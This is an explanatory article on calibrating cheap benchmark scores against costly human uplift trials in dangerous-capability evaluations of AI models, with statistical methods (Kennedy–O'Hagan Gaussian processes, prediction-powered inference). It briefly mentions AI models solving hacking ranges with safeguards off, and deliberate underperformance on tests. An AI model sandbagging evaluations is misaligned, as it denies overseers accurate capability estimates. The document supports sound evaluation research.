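# Calibrating cheap proxy evaluations against full-scale tests of dangerous AI capabilities

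## Cheap and full-scale tests of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a virus or breaking into a company's network. AI developers run these tests on new models, and their published safety plans tie decisions to the results. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a model could contribute to some harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer is supposed to pause its release or training until the risk has been addressed.

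A developer typically has days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That is long enough to run a set of exam questions, but not a trial in which people use the model in a laboratory. The largest public trial of this kind ran for eight weeks, and four new leading models came out before it ended. So developers base their decisions on a proxy evaluation, a cheap test whose score stands in for the result of a more expensive and realistic one. The more realistic test, whose result they actually want, is the full-scale evaluation.

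The gap between proxy and full-scale tests mattered less when models did worse than experts on biology questions, because developers could treat low scores as a reason to rule the danger out. METR points out that models now beat experts on most of these question sets. High scores don't establish that the danger is present, since a model may answer every question correctly and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

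### The ladder of tests

Tests of dangerous capabilities range from quick and artificial to slow and realistic. The quickest and most artificial are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software runs and scores automatically. Most consist of multiple-choice questions. The research institute Epoch AI counted the biological-risk evaluations in developers' own reports and found that such question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

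A prominent example is the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory work, with a focus on experiments that have gone wrong. In April 2026, SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for one week. The later version scored 52.0%, higher than any human expert who had taken the test.

Short automated tasks, in which the model has to produce something that works, are one step up. In the same week, SecureBio ran ABC-Bench, which has three such tasks. One is to write code that makes a liquid-handling robot join pieces of DNA. The model has a programming environment and a simulator of the robot, and SecureBio averages the score over ten runs. GPT-5.5 again did better than the median expert.

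Some tests give the model a long task to carry out as an agent, which means it works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a web search or a command line. An index page on *SecureBio* and its part in testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview lists "long-form virology tasks", in which the model must design a complicated process for acquiring a pathogen from start to finish. Agents have had mixed success on long tasks outside biology. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of a set of multi-hour research jobs but failed 75% of one group of complex coding tasks.

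A still more realistic test of hacking is the cyber range, a simulated company network that the model tries to take over. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds these. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's range "The Last Ones", a small and weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both of the OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

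The tests at the top are trials with human participants. Some take place entirely on a computer. For example, Scale Labs, working with SecureBio and two universities, gave non-experts an AI model and had them attempt biology tasks on screen. The most realistic trials take place in a laboratory, and one of these is much larger than the rest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. 77 had AI models and the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work out which materials to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The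 group with AI did not complete the core of this workflow significantly more often than the group without it.

What such a trial measures is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. "Without it" normally still allows a search engine, because the interest lies in what the model adds to the tools that people already have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express uplift as a ratio:

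U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people alone)

A value of 1 means that the model made no difference, and 5 means that people did five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds unaided, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues keep that case and flag it, since the model has made possible something that was out of reach. Others prefer to measure uplift as a difference. METR, for instance, discusses what a future gain of 15 percentage points would imply. The two measures can rank the same results differently. If success rises from 2% to 6% in one hypothetical trial and from 30% to 60% in another, the first has the larger ratio (3 against 2) but a much smaller difference (4 points against 30). A prediction of "uplift" from a cheap test therefore has to specify which measure it uses.

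The word "uplift" also suggests an improvement that may not exist, which is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label. The uplift ratio can be below 1. Vaccaro and colleagues list a study in which 15 teams planned a biological attack on paper and the ratio was 0.94, a difference from 1 that is well within chance.

Every test, from the cheapest proxy to the full-scale trial, depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. On a benchmark of software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type. With a better set of tools, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses this example to argue that a score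 is only a lower bound on capability. In a trial with people, the participants do the eliciting, so the result depends on both what the model can do and how well they use it.

### What the tests cost

The usual cost figures come from SecureBio's 2026 essay *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. It estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a trial with enough participants to detect a real effect costs millions. SecureBio calls this difference a "cost cliff".

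METR's figures for particular tests make the cliff look lower. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, which is in SecureBio's range, but $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another widely used biology benchmark. So at least one benchmark cost more to build than the largest trial cost to run. METR adds that models overtake most benchmarks within months, and if much of a benchmark's value lay in showing that models were worse than experts, then its cost per useful year is higher still. (The author of METR's post helped to run the trial and wants to see more of them, but the figures are specific enough to stand by themselves.)

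Benchmarks and trials differ most in the cost of each additional result. Once a benchmark exists, running it on a new model costs a fraction of what it took to build. Most of a trial's costs are fixed too, and METR says that adding a second AI model is straightforward once the participants are there. But that helps only with models that already exist. A model released two months later needs new participants and another eight weeks. It also needs staff, which METR considers a tighter limit than money, since the trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year. SecureBio guesses that researchers might repeat such a study annually, and METR would like one every six months.

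Some realistic tests are cheap to repeat. AISI's hardest network took five months of work, but the fastest successful run on it lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Antipov, 2026, *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*). GPT-6.2 Astra got through it 12 times (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A test with 153 novices can't be repeated this way, so full-scale results are scarcest where people are part of what is being tested.

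Smaller human trials may ease this problem somewhat. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant spent eight hours, rather than eight weeks, trying to speed up a program that trains AI models, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with the newer Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. However, the pilot compared one model with another, not with working without AI, and its software task involved no hazardous materials.

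There are currently far more public results from cheap tests than from full-scale ones. SecureBio's public dashboard of biology scores covers more than three years, nine companies and over a dozen measures. Vaccaro and colleagues found only nine public evaluations of uplift on harmful tasks. Four did not state how many people took part, and the largest of the others had 100 participants in four groups. The results also cannot simply be pooled. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work. SecureBio considers only the Active Site trial large enough to count as a proper real-world study.

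### Correlates of uplift

In an essay, SecureBio proposes a way to learn more from the few good trials. If a large trial has found some effect and a new generation of models arrives two months later, it might be possible to estimate how much the new models would help a novice without running another trial. This would require the organisers to have kept detailed records of how participants used the AI.

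Researchers would go through the trial records and find the points at which the model's advice helped a participant or led one astray. They would match each point to benchmark tasks that call for the same skill, or write new tasks where none exist. Then they would check whether differences between models in the trials also appear in the benchmark. For example, if model A failed to steer participants around a common laboratory mistake and model B succeeded, they would look for the same pattern in the matching tasks. They would also check whether the difference in uplift between the two models is matched by a difference in their scores. Benchmarks that pass would be "correlates of uplift". SecureBio estimates that they would be about ten times cheaper than trials. Developers could run them on every new model before release, and a small number of trials "could plausibly anchor" a much larger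 and cheaper programme of this kind.

The name is an analogy with vaccine research. A correlate of protection is an easily measured immune marker, such as the level of an antibody in the blood, that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine will protect people. Once large trials have tied the marker to actual illness, measuring it can partly replace another large trial. The analogy works well for the economics, but less well for what is measured, because an antibody level is measured in the vaccinated person, while a benchmark score is measured on the model with no person involved. Researchers have also barely begun the hard part, which is tying benchmark scores to real outcomes. SecureBio itself describes the link between benchmark performance and potential harm as "poorly understood".

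Vaccaro and colleagues arrive at nearly the same proposal from the statistical side. They would predict uplift from a weighted sum of benchmark scores,

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where each BM is a model's score on one benchmark and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from past trials. Human trials would then serve as spot checks, and as a second look whenever the predicted uplift crosses a threshold. The formula makes plain how much data the idea needs. To estimate a dozen weights one wants, at the very least, a dozen paired results, that is, cases for which both the cheap and the full-scale result are known. The Active Site trial does not supply even one clean pair for a single model, because participants could switch freely among models from three companies.

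METR more modestly suggests running trials twice a year to check whether the benchmarks still mean what people take them to mean, and relying on benchmarks alone in between. It limits this suggestion to releases that a developer can partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it still controls, because wrongly clearing a dangerous model is the more serious error.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) takes a first step towards the matching that SecureBio describes. It uses transcripts from the Active Site trial to compare the advice that participants received with advice from 2026 models. The mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that the newer ones no longer make. The paper compares only the advice, so what novices would have done with the better advice remains a guess, though a reasonable one.

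Engineers know a problem of the same shape. They have a fast, rough simulator and a slow, accurate one, they run the first many times and the second a few times, and they learn a correction between the two; Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan gave the standard form of this in 2000, using a probability distribution over functions that statisticians call a Gaussian process. No published study appears to have applied their method to dangerous-capability tests. Whether it could work there depends on what one has to take for granted, and Barnett and Thiergart have argued in general that developers should publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them. For correlates of uplift there are five:

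1. Correlation. Models that score higher on the proxy evaluation also tend to produce higher results in the full-scale one.
2. Smoothness. A small change in the proxy score goes with a small change in the full-scale result, without sudden jumps.
3. A stable human user. The people who will use the next model get as much out of a given level of capability as the participants in past trials did.
4. Coverage of new models. The next model is similar enough to those with paired results that the relation between the two tests still holds for it.
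5. Scores unaffected by the test. The proxy score reflects what the model can do, and not weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance or answers that leaked into its training data.

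## The Kennedy–O'Hagan model: a cheap result plus a learned correction

Kennedy and O'Hagan wrote for people who use simulators, which are programs that take inputs, such as the dimensions of a wing, and calculate an output, such as its drag. Many simulators are slow. Do and Zhang (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, mention a car-crash simulation at Ford that took between 36 and 160 hours, and a simulation of a five-storey steel frame that took 23 days to simulate five seconds of an earthquake. An engineer can't run such a program for thousands of designs. Statisticians instead fit an emulator, a statistical approximation of the simulator, to the few runs the engineer can complete.

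*Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* (O'Hagan, 2004) sets two conditions for a good emulator. At an input where the simulator has already run, it should return the known output with no uncertainty. At any other input, it should return a plausible value with a realistic range of error. Ordinary curve fitting usually fails one condition or the other. A straight line misses most of the known outputs, and a polynomial with enough terms to pass through them all tends to predict poorly between them. A properly fitted Gaussian process meets both conditions.

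### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. (Jointly normal means that each value follows a bell curve, and so does every weighted sum of the values.) It expresses what one believes about an unknown function f before seeing any of its outputs, which statisticians call the prior. Two ingredients define it completely. The mean function gives the expected value of f at each input, and people often set it to zero for convenience. The covariance function k(x, x′) states how strongly the values at two inputs x and x′ move together. A common choice is the squared exponential:

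k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ² is the variance of f at any single input, and ℓ is the length scale, the distance between inputs over which values of f tend to stay similar. If two inputs are much closer than ℓ, their values are almost the same. If they are several length scales apart, knowing one value barely helps predict the other.

Now suppose that the simulator has run at n inputs and produced the outputs y. A textbook chapter, *Regression*, gives a helpful picture of the next step. Imagine drawing a huge number of functions at random from the prior and throwing away all those that disagree with the known outputs. The functions that remain make up the posterior, which is what one should believe after seeing the data. Nobody has to do this by brute force, because normal distributions allow an exact answer. At a new input x₀, the posterior mean and variance are

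m(x₀) = k₀ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x₀) = k(x₀, x₀) − k₀ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k₀

K is the n × n matrix of covariances between the inputs that have outputs, k₀ is the vector of covariances between x₀ and each of those inputs, and I is the identity matrix. τ² is the variance of any measurement noise, which is zero for a simulator that always gives the same output for the same input.

The first formula makes the prediction a weighted sum of the known outputs, with more weight on those near x₀. The second starts from the prior variance and subtracts the amount by which the data reduce it. Suppose there is a single noise-free output, y = 2 at x = 0, and σ and ℓ both equal 1. At x₀ = 0.5 the prediction is 1.76, with a standard deviation of 0.47. At x₀ = 1 it is 1.21, with a standard deviation of 0.80. At x₀ = 3 it is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 1.00, which is almost the same as the prior.

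The outputs y do not appear in the formula for the variance. Once someone has fixed σ, ℓ and τ, the width of the error range depends only on where the runs were, and a surprising output does nothing to widen it. So a great deal rests on those three settings, and above all on the length scale. The usual way to choose them is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability that the settings assign to the outputs that actually occurred. Writing C for K + τ²I, its logarithm is

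log p(y) = −½ yᵀ C⁻¹ y − ½ log |C| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term penalises settings that make the observed outputs improbable, and the second penalises settings flexible enough to allow almost any outputs.

*Regression* shows what happens when the length scale is wrong. Its data come from a process with a length scale of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the length scale forced down to 0.3, the best-fitting noise level falls to 0.00005, the fitted curve bends sharply to hit every point, and the error range widens greatly between points. With the length scale forced up to 3, the noise estimate rises to 0.89, and most of the function's real variation is treated as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings in this case. O'Hagan also advises running the simulator at some new inputs and checking whether the outputs fall within the predicted ranges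 as often as they should.

An emulator can need far fewer runs than random sampling. O'Hagan estimates the average output of the function x + 3 sin(x/2) when x varies randomly around 3.5. An emulator fitted to three runs gives the average with a standard deviation of 0.051, and plain random sampling would need about 500 runs to do as well. Three runs are enough partly because the function changes slowly, so each run gives information about the output over a wide range of x. A function that fluctuates rapidly would need many more runs over the same range.

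A function that varies sharply is easier to model if one first fits an ordinary regression to the outputs and uses the Gaussian process only for what the regression leaves unexplained. O'Hagan notes that if the regression captures most of the variation, the remainder is smoother and needs fewer runs. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method replaces the regression with a fast simulator.

### The autoregressive equation and the Markov property

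Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, consider a program that exists in several versions, from rough and fast to accurate and slow. With two versions, write f_L(x) for the low-fidelity output at input x and f_H(x) for the high-fidelity one. The model is

f_H(x) = ρ f_L(x) + δ(x)

The scale factor ρ is a single number, and the discrepancy δ is a function of x. The model gives f_L and δ independent Gaussian process priors. People often call the equation autoregressive because it regresses each version of the program on the version below it. It extends to more than two versions, with one scale factor and one discrepancy for each step up.

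Earlier methods often used only one of the two corrections, either multiplying the cheap output by a factor or adding a term to it. Do and Zhang's review classifies such methods as multiplicative, additive or hybrid. Using both corrections matters when the cheap program gets the shape of the output right but its scale and level wrong.

The equation may look like an arbitrary choice, but it follows from an assumption that one can state in words. Once one knows the cheap result at x, the cheap results at other inputs add nothing to what one knows about the accurate result at x. Statisticians call this a Markov property. Le Gratiet (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of hierarchical multi-fidelity codes*, writes it as

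Cov( f_H(x), f_L(x′) | f_L(x) ) = 0 for all x′ ≠ x

To get from here to the equation, take the best linear prediction of f_H(x) from f_L(x). Its slope is

ρ = Cov( f_H(x), f_L(x) ) / Var( f_L(x) )

Let δ(x) = f_H(x) − ρ f_L(x). This choice of the slope ρ makes δ(x) uncorrelated with the cheap result at the same input. The Markov property then makes it uncorrelated with the cheap results at every other input, and jointly normal quantities that are uncorrelated are independent. The slope could still vary with x; Kennedy and O'Hagan keep it constant, while Le Gratiet also allows it to vary.

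The assumption can fail in ordinary cases. For example, the accurate program might produce the same curve as the cheap one but shifted sideways, so that f_H(x) = f_L(x + 0.1). The cheap result at x + 0.1 then determines the accurate result at x, while the cheap result at x does not. The equation would include the shift in δ and lose most of the information in the cheap runs.

Given the equation, the covariances take one line each. Let k_L be the covariance function of f_L and k_δ that of the discrepancy. Because δ is independent of f_L, every cross-term between them vanishes:

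| | with f_L(x′) | with f_H(x′) |
|---|---|---|
| f_L(x) | k_L(x, x′) | ρ k_L(x, x′) |
| f_H(x) | ρ k_L(x, x′) | ρ² k_L(x, x′) + k_δ(x, x′) |

For example, f_H(x) equals ρ f_L(x) + δ(x), so its covariance with f_L(x′) has two parts. The ρ f_L(x) term contributes ρ k_L(x, x′), and the δ(x) term contributes zero. In the bottom right-hand cell, ρ appears twice, once for each accurate result, and the discrepancy adds its own term.

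Prediction now works exactly as it did with one simulator. Put all the outputs, cheap ones first, into one long list z. Use the table to fill in the matrix V of covariances among them, and the row t of covariances between the unknown f_H(x₀) and each known output. If the prior means are zero and the outputs contain no noise, then

m_H(x₀) = t V⁻¹ z

s_H²(x₀) = ρ² k_L(x₀, x₀) + k_δ(x₀, x₀) − t V⁻¹ tᵀ

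The low-fidelity outputs affect the prediction through the entries of t that contain ρ. If ρ were zero, those entries would be zero, and the method would reduce to an emulator that uses only the accurate runs.

One still has to find ρ and the settings of the two covariance functions. Forrester, Sóbester and Keane (2007) set out the usual procedure in *Multi-fidelity optimization via surrogate modelling*. One first fits k_L to the runs of f_L alone. Then, at the inputs where both programs have run, one calculates the differences d = f_H − ρ f_L and chooses the ρ and k_δ that make those differences most probable. The method therefore learns the correction only from paired results, and more runs of f_L alone would not improve it.

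This procedure finds the best value of each setting and then treats that value as certain, so the error range can be too narrow when there are few paired results. Le Gratiet credits this warning to the 2000 paper itself, and proposes putting probability distributions on the settings as well. He says that prior assumptions about the settings have little effect on the predicted value but can strongly affect the stated uncertainty. That uncertainty matters at least as much as the predicted value to a developer who wants to know whether a new model might exceed a danger threshold.

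### Two small problems instead of one large one

The matrix V has a row for every run of either program, and the effort of inverting a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its size. Le Gratiet (2012), in *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments*, showed that one can avoid building it. ("Kriging" is another name for Gaussian process regression, after D. G. Krige, a South African mining engineer who used it in the 1950s to estimate the grade of ore from core samples. "Co-kriging" is the version with more than one kind of output.) The recipe has two steps. First, fit an ordinary Gaussian process to the cheap runs, which gives a mean m_L and a variance s_L² at every input. Then fit a second one to the differences d, which gives m_δ and s_δ². The prediction for the accurate program is

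m_H(x₀) = ρ m_L(x₀) + m_δ(x₀)

s_H²(x₀) = ρ² s_L²(x₀) + s_δ²(x₀)

These are exactly the mean and variance that the large matrix gives, provided the cheap program has been run at every input where the accurate one has. Knowing both outputs at an input is then equivalent to knowing the cheap output and the difference d. The cheap outputs depend only on f_L and the differences only on δ, and since f_L and δ are independent, each can be estimated separately. Le Gratiet proves the result for any number of levels.

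How much computation this saves depends on how many times each program is run. If both are run equally often, inverting the two small matrices takes about a quarter of the work of inverting the large one. With 1,000 runs of the less accurate program and 50 of the more accurate one, the saving is only about 14%, because the matrix for the 1,000 runs is almost as large as the combined one.

For AI testing, where data sets are tiny, the more useful gain is that the variance formula is easy to interpret. The first term is uncertainty about the cheap result, which more cheap runs reduce. The second is uncertainty about the correction, which only more paired results can reduce. If a developer has already run the cheap test on a new model, it knows f_L for that model, apart from noise. The first term is then close to zero, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the correction.

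### An example with four accurate runs

Forrester and colleagues illustrate the method with a pair of invented functions, which engineers have since adopted as a standard test problem. The accurate function, for x between 0 and 1, is

f_H(x) = (6x − 2)² sin(12x − 4)

Simon Fraser University's *Forrester et al. (2008) Function* lists its features: one global minimum, one local minimum, and a point where the curve flattens out before continuing in the same direction. The cheap function is a distorted copy:

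f_L(x) = 0.5 f_H(x) + 10(x − 0.5) − 5

Forrester and colleagues evaluate the cheap function at eleven evenly spaced inputs from 0 to 1, and the accurate one at only four of them, 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.

Four accurate runs are too few to approximate the accurate function well by themselves. Between x = 0.6 and x = 1, the function falls to about −6 and then rises steeply to 15.8, and none of the four runs lies between those points. A straight line between the last two runs would pass through 7.8 at x = 0.8, where the true value is −4.9. A Gaussian process fitted to the four points also does badly, as Forrester and colleagues intended when they chose a "deliberately deceptive" function.

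Rearranging the definition of f_L shows what the cheap runs contribute:

f_H(x) = 2 f_L(x) + 20 − 20x

So the true scale factor is 2, and the true discrepancy is 20 − 20x, a straight line. All the waviness of the accurate function is already in the cheap one. The differences at the four paired inputs make this visible:

| x | f_L(x) | f_H(x) | f_H(x) − 2 f_L(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.49 | 3.03 | 20 |
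| 0.4 | −5.94 | 0.11 | 12 |
| 0.6 | −4.07 | −0.15 | 8 |
| 1 | 7.91 | 15.83 | 0 |

The numbers in the third column follow no obvious pattern, while those in the last column lie on a line. Someone who knew that the correction was a straight line would only need to find ρ, the line's slope and its starting value. Three accurate runs would determine these three unknowns, and the fourth would serve as a check. To predict the accurate function at x = 0.8, one doubles the cheap result there, −4.47, and adds 20 − 16. The answer, −4.95, is correct to two decimals, even though there is no accurate run near that point.

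The actual method does not assume that the correction is a line, and it has to estimate ρ from the same four runs. Forrester and colleagues obtained 1.87, and they warn that such an estimate can be misleading when there are few accurate runs. Using 1.87 instead of 2 leaves a little of the cheap function's waviness in the correction. This leftover varies by about 2, while the true function's values span nearly 22. Their prediction was still very close to the true curve, with an estimated error of almost zero at all eleven inputs.

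(Printed versions of the example disagree about the last constant. The tutorial for Emukit, a software library, has +5 where the formula above has −5. The correction is then −20x, which is a straight line too.)

The correction needs both its multiplicative and additive parts. If ρ is fixed at 1, so that the correction only adds, the discrepancy still contains half of f_H's waviness, and four runs are too few to capture it. A correction that only multiplies has to model the ratio of f_H to f_L, which goes to infinity near x = 0.88, where f_L passes through zero.

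The example also shows how the method could fail without warning. Suppose the cheap function had an additional error of 3 sin(5πx). This term is zero at 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, so the four paired results would not change, and their differences would still lie on the same straight line. At x = 0.7, however, the cheap result would be −8.3 instead of −5.3. With a scale factor of 2, the prediction would be −10.6, while the true value is −4.6. The error range would stay narrow, because it depends on where the runs were and how smooth the four differences look. Four runs are enough only if the correction is also simple between them, which those runs cannot establish.

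Forrester and colleagues state the general condition that the correction "must be simpler to model than" the accurate function. A resemblance between the two programs helps only to the extent that it makes the correction simpler to model. If the correction wiggles as much as the accurate function does, learning it takes as many accurate runs as learning the accurate function directly.

### How much the method saves in practice

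Real programs are harder to correct than the invented pair. In the same paper, Forrester and colleagues searched for the civil aircraft wing with the least drag, varying its area, slenderness, sweep and taper. Their fast program, a set of curves that its makers had fitted to earlier wings, took 0.6 seconds, while the slow one, which calculates the airflow, took about two minutes. Both programs showed the same general trend, but the best wing according to the slow program went against it, so the correction was far from trivial.

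The search started from 100 cheap runs and 20 expensive ones. With those runs, the combined emulator had a typical error of 0.108, against 0.155 for an emulator that used only the expensive runs. Over the whole search, the combined method needed 106 expensive runs on average, including those that failed on odd shapes, while the expensive-only method needed 159. The combined method also found slightly better wings. Saving a third of the expensive runs is useful, especially since the 185 cheap runs took under two minutes in total, but the saving is much smaller than results on the invented functions suggest.

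The method is still in use. *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (Xiong, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three later related methods on a tsunami simulator and a land-surface model, and finds no single best method. One of them, a "deep" Gaussian process, allows the accurate result to depend nonlinearly on the less accurate one. It did best on the land-surface model, which had 30 accurate runs to test against. On the tsunami simulator, which had only 10, it did worse than an emulator that ignored the less accurate runs. With so few accurate runs, the extra flexibility hurt more than it helped. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a more sophisticated model could make up for a shortage of human trials.

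### The papers of 2000 and 2001

The original paper applied the model to a program that simulates an oil reservoir. Kennedy and O'Hagan combined runs of a simpler version of the program with a smaller number of runs of a more complex one. According to Forrester and colleagues, the two versions used meshes of different fineness. A mesh divides the region into cells, and a coarse one has fewer cells, which makes the calculation faster but less exact. The application used no measurements from a real reservoir. The aim was to predict the output of the more complex version, whether or not that output matched a real reservoir.

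A year later the same two statisticians published a second method, which people often confuse with the first. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, compare a simulator with observations of the real world. Their simulator has two kinds of inputs. Some, such as a location, are known for each observation. Others are tuning parameters, constants that have a true value in the case at hand but that nobody knows, such as how easily water passes through one particular block of rock. *Combining Field Data and Computer Simulations for Calibration and Prediction* uses a form of the model in which each field measurement has three parts:

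y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here η is the simulator, θ the true values of the tuning parameters, δ the discrepancy between the simulator and reality, and ε the measurement error. Before Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2001 method, people generally adjusted θ until the simulator fitted the observations as well as possible, then treated the fitted values as the true ones. The 2001 method keeps the uncertainty about θ and allows for the simulator being wrong even at the best θ. Kennedy and O'Hagan tried it on data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia and on a simulated nuclear accident.

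The discrepancy is harder to estimate here than in the earlier method. For almost any value of θ, some discrepancy will make the simulator fit the observations, so the data alone may not be enough to tell a badly tuned simulator from a faulty one. O'Hagan conceded in 2004 that there is usually very little information about the discrepancy, although it is an important part of the uncertainty.

The abbreviation KOH adds to the confusion because it refers to two models. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* uses it for the 2001 framework, which it calls "canonical", and Nuclear TALENT's *Discrepancy models with GPs* also uses it for that framework. Do and Zhang use it for the 2000 model, so readers have to check which model a study used when it reports using KOH.

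For dangerous-capability tests, the 2000 paper has the better equation. The proxy and full-scale evaluations of an AI model take the place of its two simulators. A benchmark has no tuning parameter with a true value to discover. Evaluators do adjust prompts and tools during elicitation, but not to recover a physical constant. In another respect the 2001 paper is closer. A trial with human participants is a measurement of the world, and if the organisers repeated it with other participants they would get a different number. The closest match is therefore the equation of 2000 with the measurement error of 2001:

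y_H(x) = ρ f_L(x) + δ(x) + ε

Engineers already use this combination. Forrester, in *Black-box calibration for complex systems simulation*, corrects simple computer models with sparse data from physical experiments, and Do and Zhang class both experiments and the output of accurate programs as high-fidelity data. The two results need not be in the same units. Forrester and colleagues point to a study of a possible nuclear waste site that used an easily obtained elevation map to help estimate rainfall from few measurements. Elevation isn't a rough measurement of rainfall, but it helped because the two are correlated. A benchmark score and a novice's success in the laboratory are also different quantities, but that alone doesn't prevent using one to help estimate the other. How strong the correlation has to be is a separate question.

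Noise does change the fitting. Forrester and colleagues add a noise term to the matrix for each program, so the prediction no longer has to pass exactly through the known results. This assumes the noise is equally large everywhere. *Multilevel Emulation for Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) deals with simulators of offshore wind farms whose output varies from run to run by an amount that depends on the inputs. It describes the flexible emulators for such cases as "incredibly data-hungry" and mentions an earlier comparison that used 500 input points for a simulator with a single input, far more than the number of public evaluations of uplift.

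## Inputs, outputs and noise when an AI model is tested

Forrester and colleagues could run either of their functions at any input x between 0 and 1. Writing y_H(x) = ρ f_L(x) + δ(x) + ε for an AI evaluation requires first deciding what x is. It could be a task or an AI model, and each choice leads to a different problem.

If x is a task, the AI model stays fixed. Suppose evaluators have 2,040 laboratory-planning tasks, software that scores the model's plan for any of them at almost no cost, and enough expert time to score 40 plans properly. They want to know the average score experts would give across all the tasks. This is the across-tasks problem.

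If the input x is an AI model, the tests stay fixed. Evaluators have benchmark scores for dozens of models and results from human trials for a few, and they want to predict the result of a trial for a newly trained model. This is the across-models problem, and SecureBio's "correlates of uplift" are an attempt to solve it.

Predictions across tasks and predictions across models are easy to confuse, since both use a correlation to estimate full-scale results from proxy results, but the correlations are different. Grading software might agree closely with experts about which of one model's plans are good, even if models with higher average scores help novices no more than other models do. Conversely, a benchmark might rank models correctly but not predict which tasks any one of them fails. A high correlation across tasks is therefore no evidence for a prediction across models, or vice versa.

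### Prediction-powered inference for one model

Prediction-powered inference solves the across-tasks problem well, without a Gaussian process or any assumption about how scores change from one task to the next. The name refers to the predictions of machine-learning models, which usually serve as the cheap measurements, but any cheap score will do. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) gives the version that most later work builds on.

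Evaluators pick n tasks at random and score them both ways. They score the other N tasks only the cheap way. Then they calculate

estimate = (average cheap score on the N tasks) + (average of expensive minus cheap score on the n tasks)

For example, suppose the software gives the model's plans an average of 0.62 on the 2,000 tasks that only it has scored. On the 40 random tasks, the software's average is 0.60 and the experts' is 0.45. The software's scores are therefore 0.15 too high on average, so the estimate is 0.62 − 0.15 = 0.47. This is slightly higher than the 0.45 from the experts' scores alone because the 40 tasks, judging by the software's scores, were slightly harder than the rest.

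The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the software is, because the software's average error on a random sample of tasks differs from its average error on all the tasks only by chance. The relation between the two scores can be arbitrarily jagged, since the method never predicts the expensive score on any particular task.

The method requires random sampling. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the tasks with both scores come from the same distribution as the tasks with only the software's score. If evaluators instead give the experts the 40 plans that are quickest to check, they measure the software's error on quick plans and apply it to slow ones. The estimate also holds only for the pool of tasks that the evaluators sampled from. If nobody has written a task about some route to a pathogen, no correction can make up for the omission.

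The estimate above relies fully on the cheap scores, which isn't always wise. *PPI++* adds a weight λ:

estimate = (average expensive score on the n tasks) + λ × (average cheap score on the N tasks − average cheap score on the n tasks)

With λ = 1 this is the same estimate as before, and with λ = 0 it ignores the cheap scores. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the best weight as the covariance of the two scores divided by the product of (1 + n/N) and the variance of the cheap score. When N is much larger than n, this becomes the formula for Kennedy and O'Hagan's scale factor ρ. The two methods make the same kind of correction, but here the discrepancy only has to be right on average.

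With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

Var = (σ²/n) × (1 − r² N/(N + n))

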